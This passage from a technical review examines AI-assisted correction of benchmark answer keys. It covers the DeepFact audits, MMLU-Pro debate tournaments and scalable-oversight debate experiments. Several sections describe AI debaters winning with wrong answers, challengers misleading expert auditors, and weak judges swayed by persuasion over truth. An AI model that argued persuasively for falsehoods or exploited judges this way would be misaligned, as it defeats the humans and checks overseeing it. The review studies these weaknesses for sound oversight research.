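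The audit did not correct the 16 claims that both the specialist and the challenger got wrong, which made up 29% of the specialists' original mistakes. Better challengers later exposed at least three of these errors, since only 13 hidden claims still had wrong labels after Round 3.

There is no similar breakdown for Rounds 2 and 3. A stronger challenger should be right more often, but its mistakes may be more convincing, so f could have risen even as the labels improved.

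### AI auditors and cheaper audits

Huang and colleagues then replaced the specialists with AI auditors. Each of the three agents first labelled the hidden claims alone, then chose between its own verdict and another agent's. Every pairing was more accurate than the audited agent alone. When the two versions of DeepFact-Eval audited each other, they did better than either had alone.

A weak agent auditing a strong one did about as well as a strong agent auditing a weak one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence limits the result more than the auditor's skill does. They may be right, but each auditor was also one of the two parties to the dispute, so the experiment provides little evidence about how an AI judge with no verdict of its own would perform. All three agents ran on OpenAI models, two of them on the same model, and an audit between them would not correct any error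 they shared.

The team also estimated what would happen if experts audited only some of the disputes. They replayed the recorded decisions for a random share of the disputes in each round and left the other labels unchanged.

| Share of disputes audited | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
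| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

Auditing three-quarters of the disputes gave a final accuracy only 1.4 points, or two claims, lower than auditing all of them. The next challenger can raise an unaudited dispute again, so a small budget delays corrections more than it reduces accuracy, provided that more challengers follow.

A stricter rule changed a label only if the specialist and an AI auditor both accepted the challenge. It raised Round 2 accuracy from 86% to 88%, a difference of about three claims, and lowered Round 3 accuracy from 90.9% to 90.2%, a difference of one claim. These differences are too small to show whether the rule blocks more bad revisions than good ones.

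### Scoring a challenger on labels it helped to change

Under audit-then-score, a challenger loses nothing by objecting. If the auditor rejects the objection, the challenger's answer counts as wrong, as it would have anyway. If the auditor accepts it, the challenger gains a point even when its answer is false.

In Round 1, SmolAgents agreed with the specialists' original labels on 80 of the 143 hidden claims, so ordinary scoring would have given it 56%. After the audit, it agreed with 116 of the labels (81%), but it was right about only 104 claims (73%). Its score was therefore 17 points too low under the original labels and eight points too high under the revised ones. Scoring with the revised labels gave it credit for the 16 shared errors and the four claims on which it had misled a specialist, and marked it wrong on the eight where a specialist had rejected a valid correction.

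*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a similar effect in an experiment where 410 crowdworkers assigned themes to quotations from community discussions. Workers who saw a model's suggestions tended to adopt them, and the model scored significantly higher when graded against the resulting labels than against labels people made unaided. Themes are a matter of interpretation, so those workers often had no fact to check a suggestion against. DeepFact's specialists had evidence to check, and they rejected 27 of the 63 challenges.

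The same problem affects scores on the finished benchmark. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 scores 83.4% and the best earlier system scores 69.1%, but DeepFact-Eval was the challenger in the last two rounds. This probably explains only part of the gap, since SmolAgents had also been a challenger and scores just 68.8%. Comparing the systems on the hidden claims alone would be fairer, because a challenger can't change those claims' known answers.

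Huang and colleagues know that revisions could gradually fit the benchmark to the habits of its challengers and auditors. They expect AI auditors to handle most future disputes, and will order a new expert audit once revisions have changed more than 5% of the labels. They will also keep measuring accuracy on hidden claims, and publish numbered versions with a change log so that nobody accidentally compares scores based on different labels.

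These precautions are sensible. Five per cent of the test set is about 31 labels, which limits how many bad revisions could build up between expert audits. But the specialists have now seen the answers to the hidden claims, so testing them again would require new claims.

Another safeguard seems too strict. To save money, an audit will begin only if the challenger is more accurate than the current labels on the hidden claims. An excellent objection from a weaker system would not be audited.

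### Planted errors and real disputes

The hidden claims may also have been easier to catch than natural mistakes. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) compares planted and natural errors in long image captions. It scores how well a model marks the wrong words, from 0 to 1. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview scored 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on natural ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. A planted error is a small change to a clean text, while a model's own errors tend to run through the whole description. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of research on detecting false statements by AI, warns that results on artificial errors may not carry over to natural ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten papers, gives this as its most important limitation.

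DeepFact's planted errors were easy to prove once someone had pointed them out, even though the specialists missed at least a quarter of them. An auditor only has to open the two papers to settle the swapped citations. By contrast, one of the real claims in the reports is that reinforcement learning is the "most promising approach" to scheduling projects under uncertainty. The specialist marked it inconclusive because recent reviews contained few direct comparisons with other methods. A challenger could find plenty of papers that call the approach promising, but no single source would settle it.

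Huang and colleagues also examined real disputes on SciFact, an older benchmark that labels scientific claims using paper abstracts. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from 29 of the 188 labels they tested. In 12 of these cases, they judged that SciFact's own evidence did not support its label. One such label endorsed the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. According to the abstract, common variants of the gene showed no convincing link to the disease, but a rare mutation appeared in 0.7% of patients and 0.4% of healthy women.

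For the other 17 disputes, experts compared SciFact's case with DeepFact-Eval's without knowing which was which. This is much closer to a dispute over an answer key than the hidden claims are. The experts preferred DeepFact-Eval's case in four disputes and SciFact's in six, and were not confident enough to decide the remaining seven (41%). Huang and colleagues nevertheless estimate DeepFact-Eval's true accuracy on SciFact at 94.7%. That estimate counts all 12 faults in the evidence as wins for their system, although a label with poor evidence can still be right.

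The challenger did better on ExpertQA, a set of AI answers that experts had rated sentence by sentence. Experts who saw neither the label nor DeepFact-Eval's verdict agreed with DeepFact-Eval in 28 of 30 disputes. They could use search engines and AI tools, though, and may have picked up some of the same mistakes as DeepFact-Eval from them.

### What the missing defender might change

In audit-then-score, nobody defends the old label against the challenger's evidence. The only case for the label is a short rationale written before the challenge. In this experiment the auditor had written the label and could remember the reasons for it, which partly made up for the lack of a reply. An outside auditor might accept more challenges, both good and bad. Outside auditors may also defer to the original annotator, as second annotators from a slightly different speciality often did in the team's pilot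 study.

The challengers were also not trying to mislead anyone. They objected only when they had reached a different verdict, so they never attacked the 64 correct labels that SmolAgents agreed with. A challenger in a debate has to attack whichever key it is given, and if the key is right, it will look for the most convincing misleading evidence. For example, DeepFact-Eval once accepted a claim that researchers had trained a special model to score long texts, because a later paper described their work that way. The specialist checked the original work and found that the researchers had only used existing models. A debater could cite the later paper accurately and still win with a false claim. The 17% false-overturn rate therefore probably underestimates the rate in a debate with a weak defender.

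An opposing case might not help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with crowdworkers who checked AI-written sentences. They focused on 280 sentences for which an AI fact-checker had low confidence and was right about 60% of the time. Without help, the workers were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had misjudged.

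Workers who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict reached 86% accuracy when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. DeepFact's specialists received this kind of help from a challenger. Workers who saw only the search results and quotations reached 79.3% when the AI was right and were not misled when it was wrong.

Another group of workers saw two full AI cases, one for each verdict. Adding the second case kept the AI from misleading them but also removed the benefit of its help. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of unaided workers, whether the AI's usual verdict was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the workers may have ignored both cases. The workers were not specialists, and neither case responded to the other, so nobody pointed out which quotation failed to support its conclusion.

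## MMLU-Pro debates: one model is told to defend the official answer

DeepFact had challengers but no defender. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, which Linbo Cao and Jinman Zhao presented at the 2025 COLM conference, used both in thousands of debates over questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Cao and Zhao wanted to rank models and assumed the answer keys were right, but their results also show how much whether a key survives a debate can depend on which model defends it.

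### How the debates worked

Cao and Zhao kept each question and its official answer and removed the other options. They gave one model the official answer to defend. They told a second model that this answer was wrong and that it had to propose and defend an alternative. A third model, the judge, saw the question and the exchange but not which answer was official. After two rounds, it could name a winner or ask for another round, with a maximum of five rounds in total.

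Removing the options meant the challenger never had to defend an obviously wrong one. Cao and Zhao had one model defend the official answer because two debaters who chose freely might both be wrong, and the verdict would then depend on the judge's biases. This reasoning assumes that the official answer is right. If it is wrong and the challenger picks another wrong answer, the judge has to choose between two wrong answers, which is the situation Cao and Zhao wanted to avoid.

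The researchers also told the judge that it did not need to work out the right answer, "only which debater presented more convincing arguments". A judge could follow that instruction and still reject a correct key. The judge may also sometimes have been able to guess which answer was official, because the challenger's instructions included the phrase "the original answer", which a challenger could easily repeat.

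### How reliable the keys are

Most of MMLU-Pro's keys are probably right. According to *MMLU-Pro* (2024), the benchmark's 12,032 questions come mainly from MMLU, and the rest come from a website of worked science problems and two existing datasets. GPT-4-Turbo extracted short answers from the website's solutions and wrote extra wrong options so that most questions had ten options. Expert reviewers then found 844 wrong answers, including 483 from the website and 350 from MMLU.

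Some wrong keys remained in MMLU-Pro, and Land and Bikel found that some had passed unchanged into later benchmarks. When annotators examined 120 of GPT-4o's misses, they attributed 2% to faulty annotation. GPT-4o missed about 27% of the questions, so this is roughly half a per cent of the benchmark, not counting any wrong keys that GPT-4o matched. Even if the true rate is several times higher, a random sample of 50 questions would contain only one or two wrong keys.

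A second right answer is a more common problem. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to look for flaws in multiple-choice questions. The judges flagged 22% of the MMLU-Pro questions they examined for having a right answer among the wrong options, compared with 10% for MMLU. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", but "does not change" is among the wrong options.

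AI judges make mistakes, so the 22% is approximate. Removing the answer options doesn't solve the problem, because a challenger can still propose an answer that happens to be right. It may even make the problem worse for questions that begin "Which of the following", since these can have many right answers without the options.

### What the tournament found

Cao and Zhao drew 50 questions at random. Each of eleven models debated every other model twice on each question, once as defender and once as challenger, for a total of 5,500 debates and 1,000 per model. GPT-4o was both a debater and the judge.

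DeepSeek V3 won the most debates, 759, and Mistral 7B the fewest, 230. The debate ranking was close to the models' ranking when they answered the same questions as an ordinary test, with a rank correlation of 0.89. If one model beat a second and the second beat a third, the first nearly always beat the third. GPT-4o came fifth in the debates and third on the ordinary test, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured itself.

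A second tournament used all 448 GPQA questions and five models with downloadable weights, and the models' ranking was again consistent. The judge, Llama 4 Scout, also competed and won between 78% and 87% of its debates against each opponent. It may have been the best debater or may have preferred its own arguments.

Cao and Zhao ran seven tournaments between the same four models, each with a different judge, to see whether the choice of judge mattered. Six of the seven judges produced the same ranking, though the models' win counts were closer together under the weaker judges. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the best debater won 233 of its 300 debates and the worst won 61. With Llama 3.1 8B, they won 167 and 127. The agreement makes the ranking more trustworthy, but the judges could all have preferred the same persuasive model when it was wrong.

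Cao and Zhao also trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the 50 questions and their answers. Its score on the ordinary test rose from 50% to 82%, but it won only 16% of its debates against DeepSeek V3, compared with 17% before training. They conclude that debate exposes memorisation. That seems right, at least for defending an answer, because the model won just two more of its 50 debates as defender after training on all the official answers.

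The trained copy was also one of the seven judges. If it had favoured the answers it had memorised, defenders would have won more often, and the four debaters' totals would have moved closer together because each model defended equally often. The totals moved slightly apart instead, which is mildly reassuring about judges that have seen a benchmark's keys, although a judge told to decide which answer is right might rely more on its memory.

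### The same keys with different defenders

For a few pairings, Cao and Zhao report the percentage of debates a model won in each role. The table shows those percentages as the number of official answers, out of 50, that were successfully defended.

| Defender | Challenger | Official answers that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | DeepSeek V3 | 5 (10%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek V3 | 11 (22%) |
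| DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 44 (88%) |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek V3 | 13 (26%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 47 (94%) |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 24 (48%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 28 (56%) |

The 10% win rate for Mistral 7B comes from Cao and Zhao's text, and none of their tables splits that pairing's results by role. They write that the model won so rarely "even when provided with the correct answer", so the figure should cover only the debates where it defended the official answer.

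Cao and Zhao take the 10% as a sign that debate measures real competence. Mistral 7B had answered only 34% of the questions correctly on its own, so it often had to defend an answer it could not have worked out. It probably made mistakes that DeepSeek V3 could point out. That is a fair way to compare the two models, but someone using the debates to check the answer keys would see the official answer lose in 45 of 50 cases.

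Nearly all of the 45 official answers that DeepSeek V3 argued against successfully were probably right. On the ordinary test, it had chosen the official answer to 37 of the 50 questions. Since it lost only five debates to Mistral 7B, it must have won against at least 32 of its own answers.

The debates between DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 8B show the same effect more clearly, because the table includes results with each model as the defender. With the same questions, keys and judge, 22% of official answers survived when Llama defended them and 88% when DeepSeek V3, the stronger model, did. The average over both roles was 55%. In the most even pairing, between the two versions of Llama, 52% survived.

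GPT-4o judged these debates. On the ordinary test, with up to ten options and no arguments to read, it had picked the official answer to 72% of the questions. After a debate, it had only two options and chose the official answer little more than half the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-4o was asked to pick the better argument in the debates, and some of the challengers' answers may have been right. Still, these results don't suggest that the debates helped GPT-4o recognise a correct key.

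### Rules that favour the defender

Two default rules favored the official answer. The first gave the defender the win if the judge had not named a winner after five rounds. Cao and Zhao count just over 11,000 rounds in the 5,500 debates, so most debates must have ended after the minimum of two rounds, and this rule can't have applied often.

The second rule gave the defender the win whenever the program could not read the judge's verdict. It decided almost every debate in the tournament judged by Mistral 7B, the weakest of the seven judges, because that model kept failing to give its verdict in the required form. Each of the four debaters won between 149 and 151 of its 300 debates and was the defender in 150, so the defender must have won almost every time.

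These defaults cancel out in a ranking tournament, because every model benefits from them equally, but not when the aim is to check the keys. Mistral 7B upheld almost every official answer, so it would look like a nearly perfect judge if all the keys were right, even though it would have upheld almost every wrong key too.

Keeping a key makes sense when the judge can't decide, but the benchmark's maintainers should record the case as undecided so that the key doesn't look verified.

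### Does rhetoric count for less on hard questions?

Cao and Zhao anticipate the objection that debate rewards persuasion over truth. They reply that the risk shrinks as questions get harder, because rhetoric without substance doesn't work in subjects such as mathematics, physics and medicine. As evidence, they point out that the judges preferred the models with stronger reasoning and that the best debaters also did well on the ordinary test.

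But the judges would also produce this result if they favored the more skilled debater, since models that know more usually argue better. Every model spent half its debates attacking the official answer, and the stronger models generally won more of those too. If the official answers were correct, then the stronger models were generally better at winning with wrong answers.

The reply also conflates hard questions with questions that are too hard for the judge. Bluffing may be difficult on a hard question if the judge can check each step, but it gets easier when the judge can't tell that the substance is missing.

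Cao and Zhao do not break their results down by difficulty, so their data can't show whether rhetoric matters less on harder questions. The GPQA debates could have tested this. If it does, official answers should have been upheld more often there, even with a weak defender, but the published win rates combine the two roles. They show only that Llama 4 Scout beat every opponent by a wide margin, so either ability or Scout's preference for its own arguments still mattered a lot. Elasky and Nakasako, whose debaters chose their own answers, found that debate led to less accurate verdicts than consultancy at every level of difficulty. Cao and Zhao list judges' preference for persuasive arguments over correct ones as a subject for further research.

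### Separating truth from skill

An experiment that separated the two would have to include keys that experts have already found to be wrong. These could come from MMLU, and the challenger would defend the expert's correction. When the key is right, the challenger would defend the most tempting wrong answer. Each pair of models would debate every question twice, swapping sides for the second debate, as in Cao and Zhao's tournament.

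The debaters should also be about equally good. Some pairs from the tournament look suitable, such as Mixtral 8×7B and Mixtral 8×22B, which won 395 and 385 debates. The judge should decide which answer is right or reject both, and the researchers should count unreadable verdicts separately. The same judge should also choose between the two answers without a debate, to show whether the arguments helped.

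With invented numbers, the results for an unequal pair might look like this.

| | Stronger model defends | Weaker model defends |
|---|---|---|
| Right keys that survive | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong keys that survive | 50% | 20% |

In this example, changing the defender makes a difference of 30 percentage points, and whether the key is right makes a difference of 40. Cao and Zhao's debates between DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 8B provide only the first row, the survival rates for correct keys, at about 88% and 22%. The verdicts would be no help in deciding which keys to change if wrong keys had survived just as often, but they would be quite useful, despite the large effect of skill, if wrong keys had survived only 30% and 2% of the time.

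Maintainers could also swap the sides in real disputes and replace a key only if the challenger won both debates. DeepSeek V3 failed to defend six of the 50 official answers against Llama 3.1 8B, so maintainers using this rule would have replaced at most six keys. With one debate per question and a randomly chosen defender, they would have replaced about 22. The stricter rule would also keep some wrong keys, because a strong defender can win with a wrong answer. But if DeepSeek V3 can't defend an answer against a much weaker model, an expert should probably review it.

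Cao and Zhao promised to publish the 50 questions and the debate logs, which might show what was wrong with those six. The page for them, *DebateQA Benchmark Dataset*, was still empty in July 2026.

The experiment would also need newer models. The eleven in the main tournament date from 2024 or earlier, and the best of them matched only 80% of the keys. Newer models should be better at judging but also at arguing for wrong answers, and it isn't obvious which improvement matters more. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) reports that with models from 2026, debate did help once the judge was capable enough.

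## Debate experiments with weaker judges: accuracy and persuasion

GPT-4o, the judge in Cao and Zhao's main tournament, could answer 72% of the questions without hearing an argument. In the experiments that established debate's reputation, judges could do little more than guess on their own, because only the debaters had read the story containing the answers. Those judges did well after hearing the debates. Debate has helped judges much less on science questions, where the debaters have no such story to draw on.

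### People argue about a story the judge has not read

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, and were about science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. The judge saw only their arguments and the short excerpts of the story that they chose to reveal. Software highlighted genuine quotations so that debaters couldn't pass off invented ones as real.

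After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and could stop or pay a small penalty to continue. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the keyed answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stays at 50% scores −1 before penalties, one at 90% scores about −0.15, and one who puts only 5% on the keyed answer scores −4.3. Bluffing is therefore expensive.

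Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) recount in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that earlier debates on the same test, limited to one or two turns, had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. This time judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates also took fewer rounds, an average of 2.7 compared with 4 for consultancies.

The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helped. In 13 of the 25 consultancies they got wrong, judges never got the dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage, which an opposing debater would have had a strong reason to quote. Judges also got 24 debates wrong, and in 11 of these the honest debater failed to use important evidence that a more skilled debater might have used.

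When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than they did and was bad at lying. In consultancies, judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%), perhaps because its lies were easy to spot.

### Debaters selected for persuasion

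Akbir Khan and colleagues got much better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used the same reading test and again hid the story from the judge. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince the judge. This selection did not use the answer key.

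| Who argued | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Persuasive models (Khan and colleagues) | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Persuasive models (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed a little over 60% of the gap between a judge who guesses and one who has the text. Human judges also knew fairly well when they might be wrong. On the 65% of questions where they were at least 75% confident, their accuracy rose to 94%. Letting the judge ask questions during the debate made no difference.

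The result about persuasion needs a little arithmetic. Khan and colleagues gave each debater two Elo ratings, like those of chess players: one for debates in which it argued for the right answer (E_C) and one for debates in which it argued for a wrong answer (E_I). If a model debates an equally good copy of itself, these ratings predict that the judge will pick the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C)/400))

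The judge's expected accuracy is 50% when the debater is rated equally on the truthful and false sides, 64% when its rating on the truthful side is 100 points higher, and 76% when it is 200 points higher. A more persuasive debater therefore improves the judge's accuracy only if its rating rises more on the truthful side. If both ratings rise by 300 points, the debater is far more persuasive but the judge is no more accurate.

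In a tournament of 20 debaters, the more persuasive a debater was overall, the larger its advantage when it had the right answer. In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan's team thinks this is because models trained to be honest start out poor at arguing for falsehoods and so have more room to improve at it.

These results depended on quotations that the judge could trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was correct. They leave open whether debate would work for a science question that requires quoting the published literature.

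### Questions with no text to quote

Unlike a question about a story, a question about chemistry has no single text that both sides accept as the source of the answer. A debater can quote a textbook, but the judge has to decide whether the book is reliable and whether the passage applies. This was a problem in the dispute over ampules, where an official-looking slide seems to have misled the AI tools. Quotations also can't settle a dispute about a step in a calculation.

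Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much this matters by having copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debate 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters could quote an article hidden from the judge. In the other six, which included MMLU, GPQA and a set of questions with images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. On text questions without an article, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Kenton and colleagues admit that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

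GPQA appeared in both forms. In the version with a hidden article, the article explained the answer. For a disputed key, the obvious equivalent is the question writer's own explanation, but quoting it accurately would only show what the writer believed. The researchers also picked each question's wrong answer at random from the other options, so it may have been easier to reject than the alternative in a real dispute.

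In most debate experiments the researchers assign the sides, but this study also included cases in which a model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to a dispute over an answer key. On text questions without an article, the model's choice matched the key 84% of the time. Judges who heard only a single consultant tended to accept its choice whether it was right or wrong. When a second model argued against that choice, judges did slightly worse if the choice was right and much better if it was wrong. A benchmark maintainer would want that improvement when a strong model agrees with a wrong key.

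Changing the number of rounds made no significant difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step before ruling either made no difference or lowered accuracy, possibly because a weak judge then relied more on its own reasoning than on the debaters'. Judges also favoured answers in a particular position, more so in debates than in other conditions, so a maintainer should at least randomise which side appears first.

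Judges in the reading experiments had no prior opinion about the story, but someone ruling on a disputed key may well already have an opinion about the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people who already held mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Both groups judged claims more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy, though the mainstream group benefited more. Among mainstream judges who started wrong and stayed wrong, consultancy increased confidence more than debate did (20.0% compared with 9.9%).

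### Expert models that disagree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Yuyang Jiang, Chacha Chen and colleagues used disagreements that arose naturally when two strong models answered questions from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA, a larger set of graduate-level questions. They kept the 620 disagreements in which one model's answer matched the key. A much weaker model, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma 3 4B, then had to find the right answer.

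The researchers compared three ways of helping the judge. In debate, each expert defended its original answer for five turns. In "double consultancy", each expert wrote five arguments without seeing the other's, and the judge read both sets. In "disagreement resolution", the experts tried to identify the exact point on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer. The table gives judge accuracy, averaged over two pairs of experts and two judges.

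| Questions | Stronger expert alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 63% | 56% | 57% | 71% |
| SuperGPQA | 69% | 59% | 52% | 66% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 62% | 55% | 38% | 49% |
| All | 65% | 57% | 49% | 62% |

The judges' 49% accuracy with debate was no better than chance, because the debate in effect left them with two options. Without help they got about 20%, but they were choosing among all the options. A judge who ignored the arguments and always believed the stronger expert would have beaten all three methods overall.

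The averages combine judges with different results. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini reached 64% and 69% after debates between the two pairs of experts, about four points better than the stronger expert in each pair. Gemma 3 4B reached 50% and 47% with the same pairs. With one pair, the team also tried GPT-4 as a judge and found that disagreement resolution helped most when the judge was weakest, while debate did slightly better with stronger judges. This pattern is consistent with a more recent finding by Elasky and colleagues that debate helps a sufficiently capable judge, though the judges tested here are far behind current models.

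### Right answers abandoned under discussion

Disagreement resolution did best because the experts nearly always came to agree, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The outcome therefore depended almost entirely on the experts, who sometimes agreed on the wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4 matched the key in 64% of its disagreements with GPT-4o before discussion, but the judges matched the key in only 38% or 39% afterward.

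Jiang and colleagues recorded how often each expert kept or dropped an answer at each turn. Their percentages imply that GPT-4o gave up right answers 86% of the time and wrong ones 87% of the time, so the judge could learn almost nothing from its changes of answer. Kimi K2 Thinking's changes were more informative, since it gave up right answers 27% of the time and wrong ones 48%. The medical audit treated a defender's concession as evidence against the key, which makes sense with a defender like Kimi but not with one like GPT-4o.

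Discussion can also hurt when there is no judge. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had three small models discuss each question for two rounds and then vote. Compared with voting without discussion, accuracy fell for all ten combinations of models on a test of common sense and for seven on MMLU, although some of the drops were within the margin of error. The largest drop was from 40% to 28%, on MMLU. Six of the ten combinations improved on school mathematics, where a model can check a sum. Models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and promising them a reward for correct answers did not help.

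Newer models may change their answers less often. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) ran discussions between models such as GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8 on 50 questions of political and social opinion. In over 90% of comparisons, a model ended with the option it had started with. Instructions to be friendly or hostile changed how much the models said they agreed, but hardly ever changed their choice. Because opinion questions have no right answer, this doesn't show that the models would keep a correct answer in chemistry. It does suggest that a model's disagreement is not evidence of anything when the model has been told to disagree.

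In a debate with fixed sides, debaters cannot change their answers, and the judge may believe the wrong side. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) found this in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, where models had to decide whether a piece of AI-written work contained an error. One debater argued that it did and the other that it did not. For four of six pairs of models, debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the stronger model alone. In the three pairs examined most closely, the share of real errors that the judge caught fell sharply. Debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and confidently dismissed sound objections.

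This is the closest these experiments come to entrenchment, because the judge lets an error stand after one side points it out. The comparison is imperfect because one of the two debaters also acted as the judge. Chen and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues were also both promoting a cooperative alternative, and may have put less effort into making debate work.

Chen and colleagues also explain why competition alone guarantees nothing. A careful judge starts with some odds that the key is right. Each argument should shift those odds according to how much likelier the debater would be to make it if the key were right than if it were wrong. On a logarithmic scale the shifts add up:

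final log-odds = initial log-odds + shift from defender + shift from challenger

If a defender would repeat the writer's explanation whether the answer key is right or wrong, that explanation should not change the judge's belief. In the worst case, every argument is like this and a careful judge learns nothing. A judge who is impressed by confidence can end up less accurate than before the debate. A verified quotation from a story is different because a debater can produce it only if it is in the story, which probably explains much of the success of the reading experiments.

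### Scoring the judge against a doubtful key

All these percentages come from comparing the judge's verdict with an answer key, and a wrong key rewards the wrong verdict.

Suppose that a share e of the keys is wrong, that the rival answer is right whenever the key is wrong, and that the judge picks the right answer with probability a in either case. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − e)a + e(1 − a)

With a = 0.85 and e = 0.20, this is 0.68 + 0.03 = 0.71. A judge who is right 85% of the time appears to be right 71% of the time. The formula can also be written as

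measured accuracy − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(a − 0.5)

which shows that wrong keys pull every result towards 50%. With e = 0.20, a true lead of ten points for debate over consultancy would show up as six. The order stays the same, so wrong keys don't threaten the finding that debate beats consultancy.

Wrong keys don't excuse bad results either. Jiang and colleagues' 49% for debate means a true accuracy of about 50%, unless close to half the keys were wrong. Their 38% on Humanity's Last Exam is harder to explain. Under the formula, a judge who is better than chance can't appear worse than chance if fewer than half the keys are wrong. Either most of the keys in that selection were wrong, which is far above the estimates for the exam, or the judges preferred the wrong side. Some judges may also have picked an option that neither expert had defended. Favouring the weaker expert doesn't explain the result,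 because judges still scored between 24% and 41% after the team balanced how often each expert was right.

Keeping only questions on which models disagree can raise or lower the share of wrong keys. Suppose 10% of keys are wrong and two models each independently match a right key 90% of the time. If the wrong keys are tempting and each model matches them 30% of the time, about 21% of the questions on which exactly one model matches the key have wrong keys. If each model matches wrong keys only 5% of the time, that share falls below 6%, because both models usually reject a wrong key and the question is dropped.

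Selecting questions on which a model contradicts the key is more likely to raise e. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues chose 319 questions from the medical set MedQA so that GPT-4 had missed the keyed answer on 80% of them. Two clinicians then answered each question, spending a median of 29 minutes on it. On 97 questions (30%), neither clinician chose the keyed answer. Many of those keys may be right, since the clinicians had mostly trained for British practice and the questions came from the US, but an experiment that scored its judges on all 319 would have produced unreliable accuracy figures.

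The formula also assumes that judges are equally good with right and wrong keys. Entrenchment means that they aren't. In terms of the correction rate s and the false-overturn rate f,

true accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − f) + es

measured accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − s)

The table compares two imaginary judges when 20% of the keys are wrong.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys replaced (s) | 90% | 40% |
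| Right keys replaced (f) | 10% | 10% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Measured accuracy | 74% | 84% |

Judge B accepts most of the wrong keys but has the higher measured accuracy, so anyone who used that measure to choose a judge for disputed keys would choose B.

In the first of the reading experiments, Michael and colleagues asked judges to predict which answer the question writer had marked as correct, and explained to everyone how the writers had produced the questions. They acknowledge that some debates were therefore about what the writer had in mind and what mistakes the writer might have made. That is reasonable for an experiment on a reading test, but a judge who took the same approach to a disputed answer key would always have a reason to keep it.

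Wrong keys did little damage in the reading experiments because both teams used only questions on which every earlier reader with unlimited time had chosen the keyed answer. Debaters who had read the stories still rated about 10% of the keys arguable and 3% wrong, and Michael and colleagues estimated from these ratings that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%. Filtering the questions this way makes the results more trustworthy but less relevant to this report, because it removed the questions that people dispute.

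### Errors that experts have marked

FindTheFlaws helps researchers check whether a judge rejected an answer because of its real error or because of a better-sounding one that a debater made up. For most of its flawed solutions, an expert has marked where the reasoning goes wrong or described the error. It covers GPQA Diamond as well as medicine, mathematics, programming, law, surgery and the invented language Lojban.

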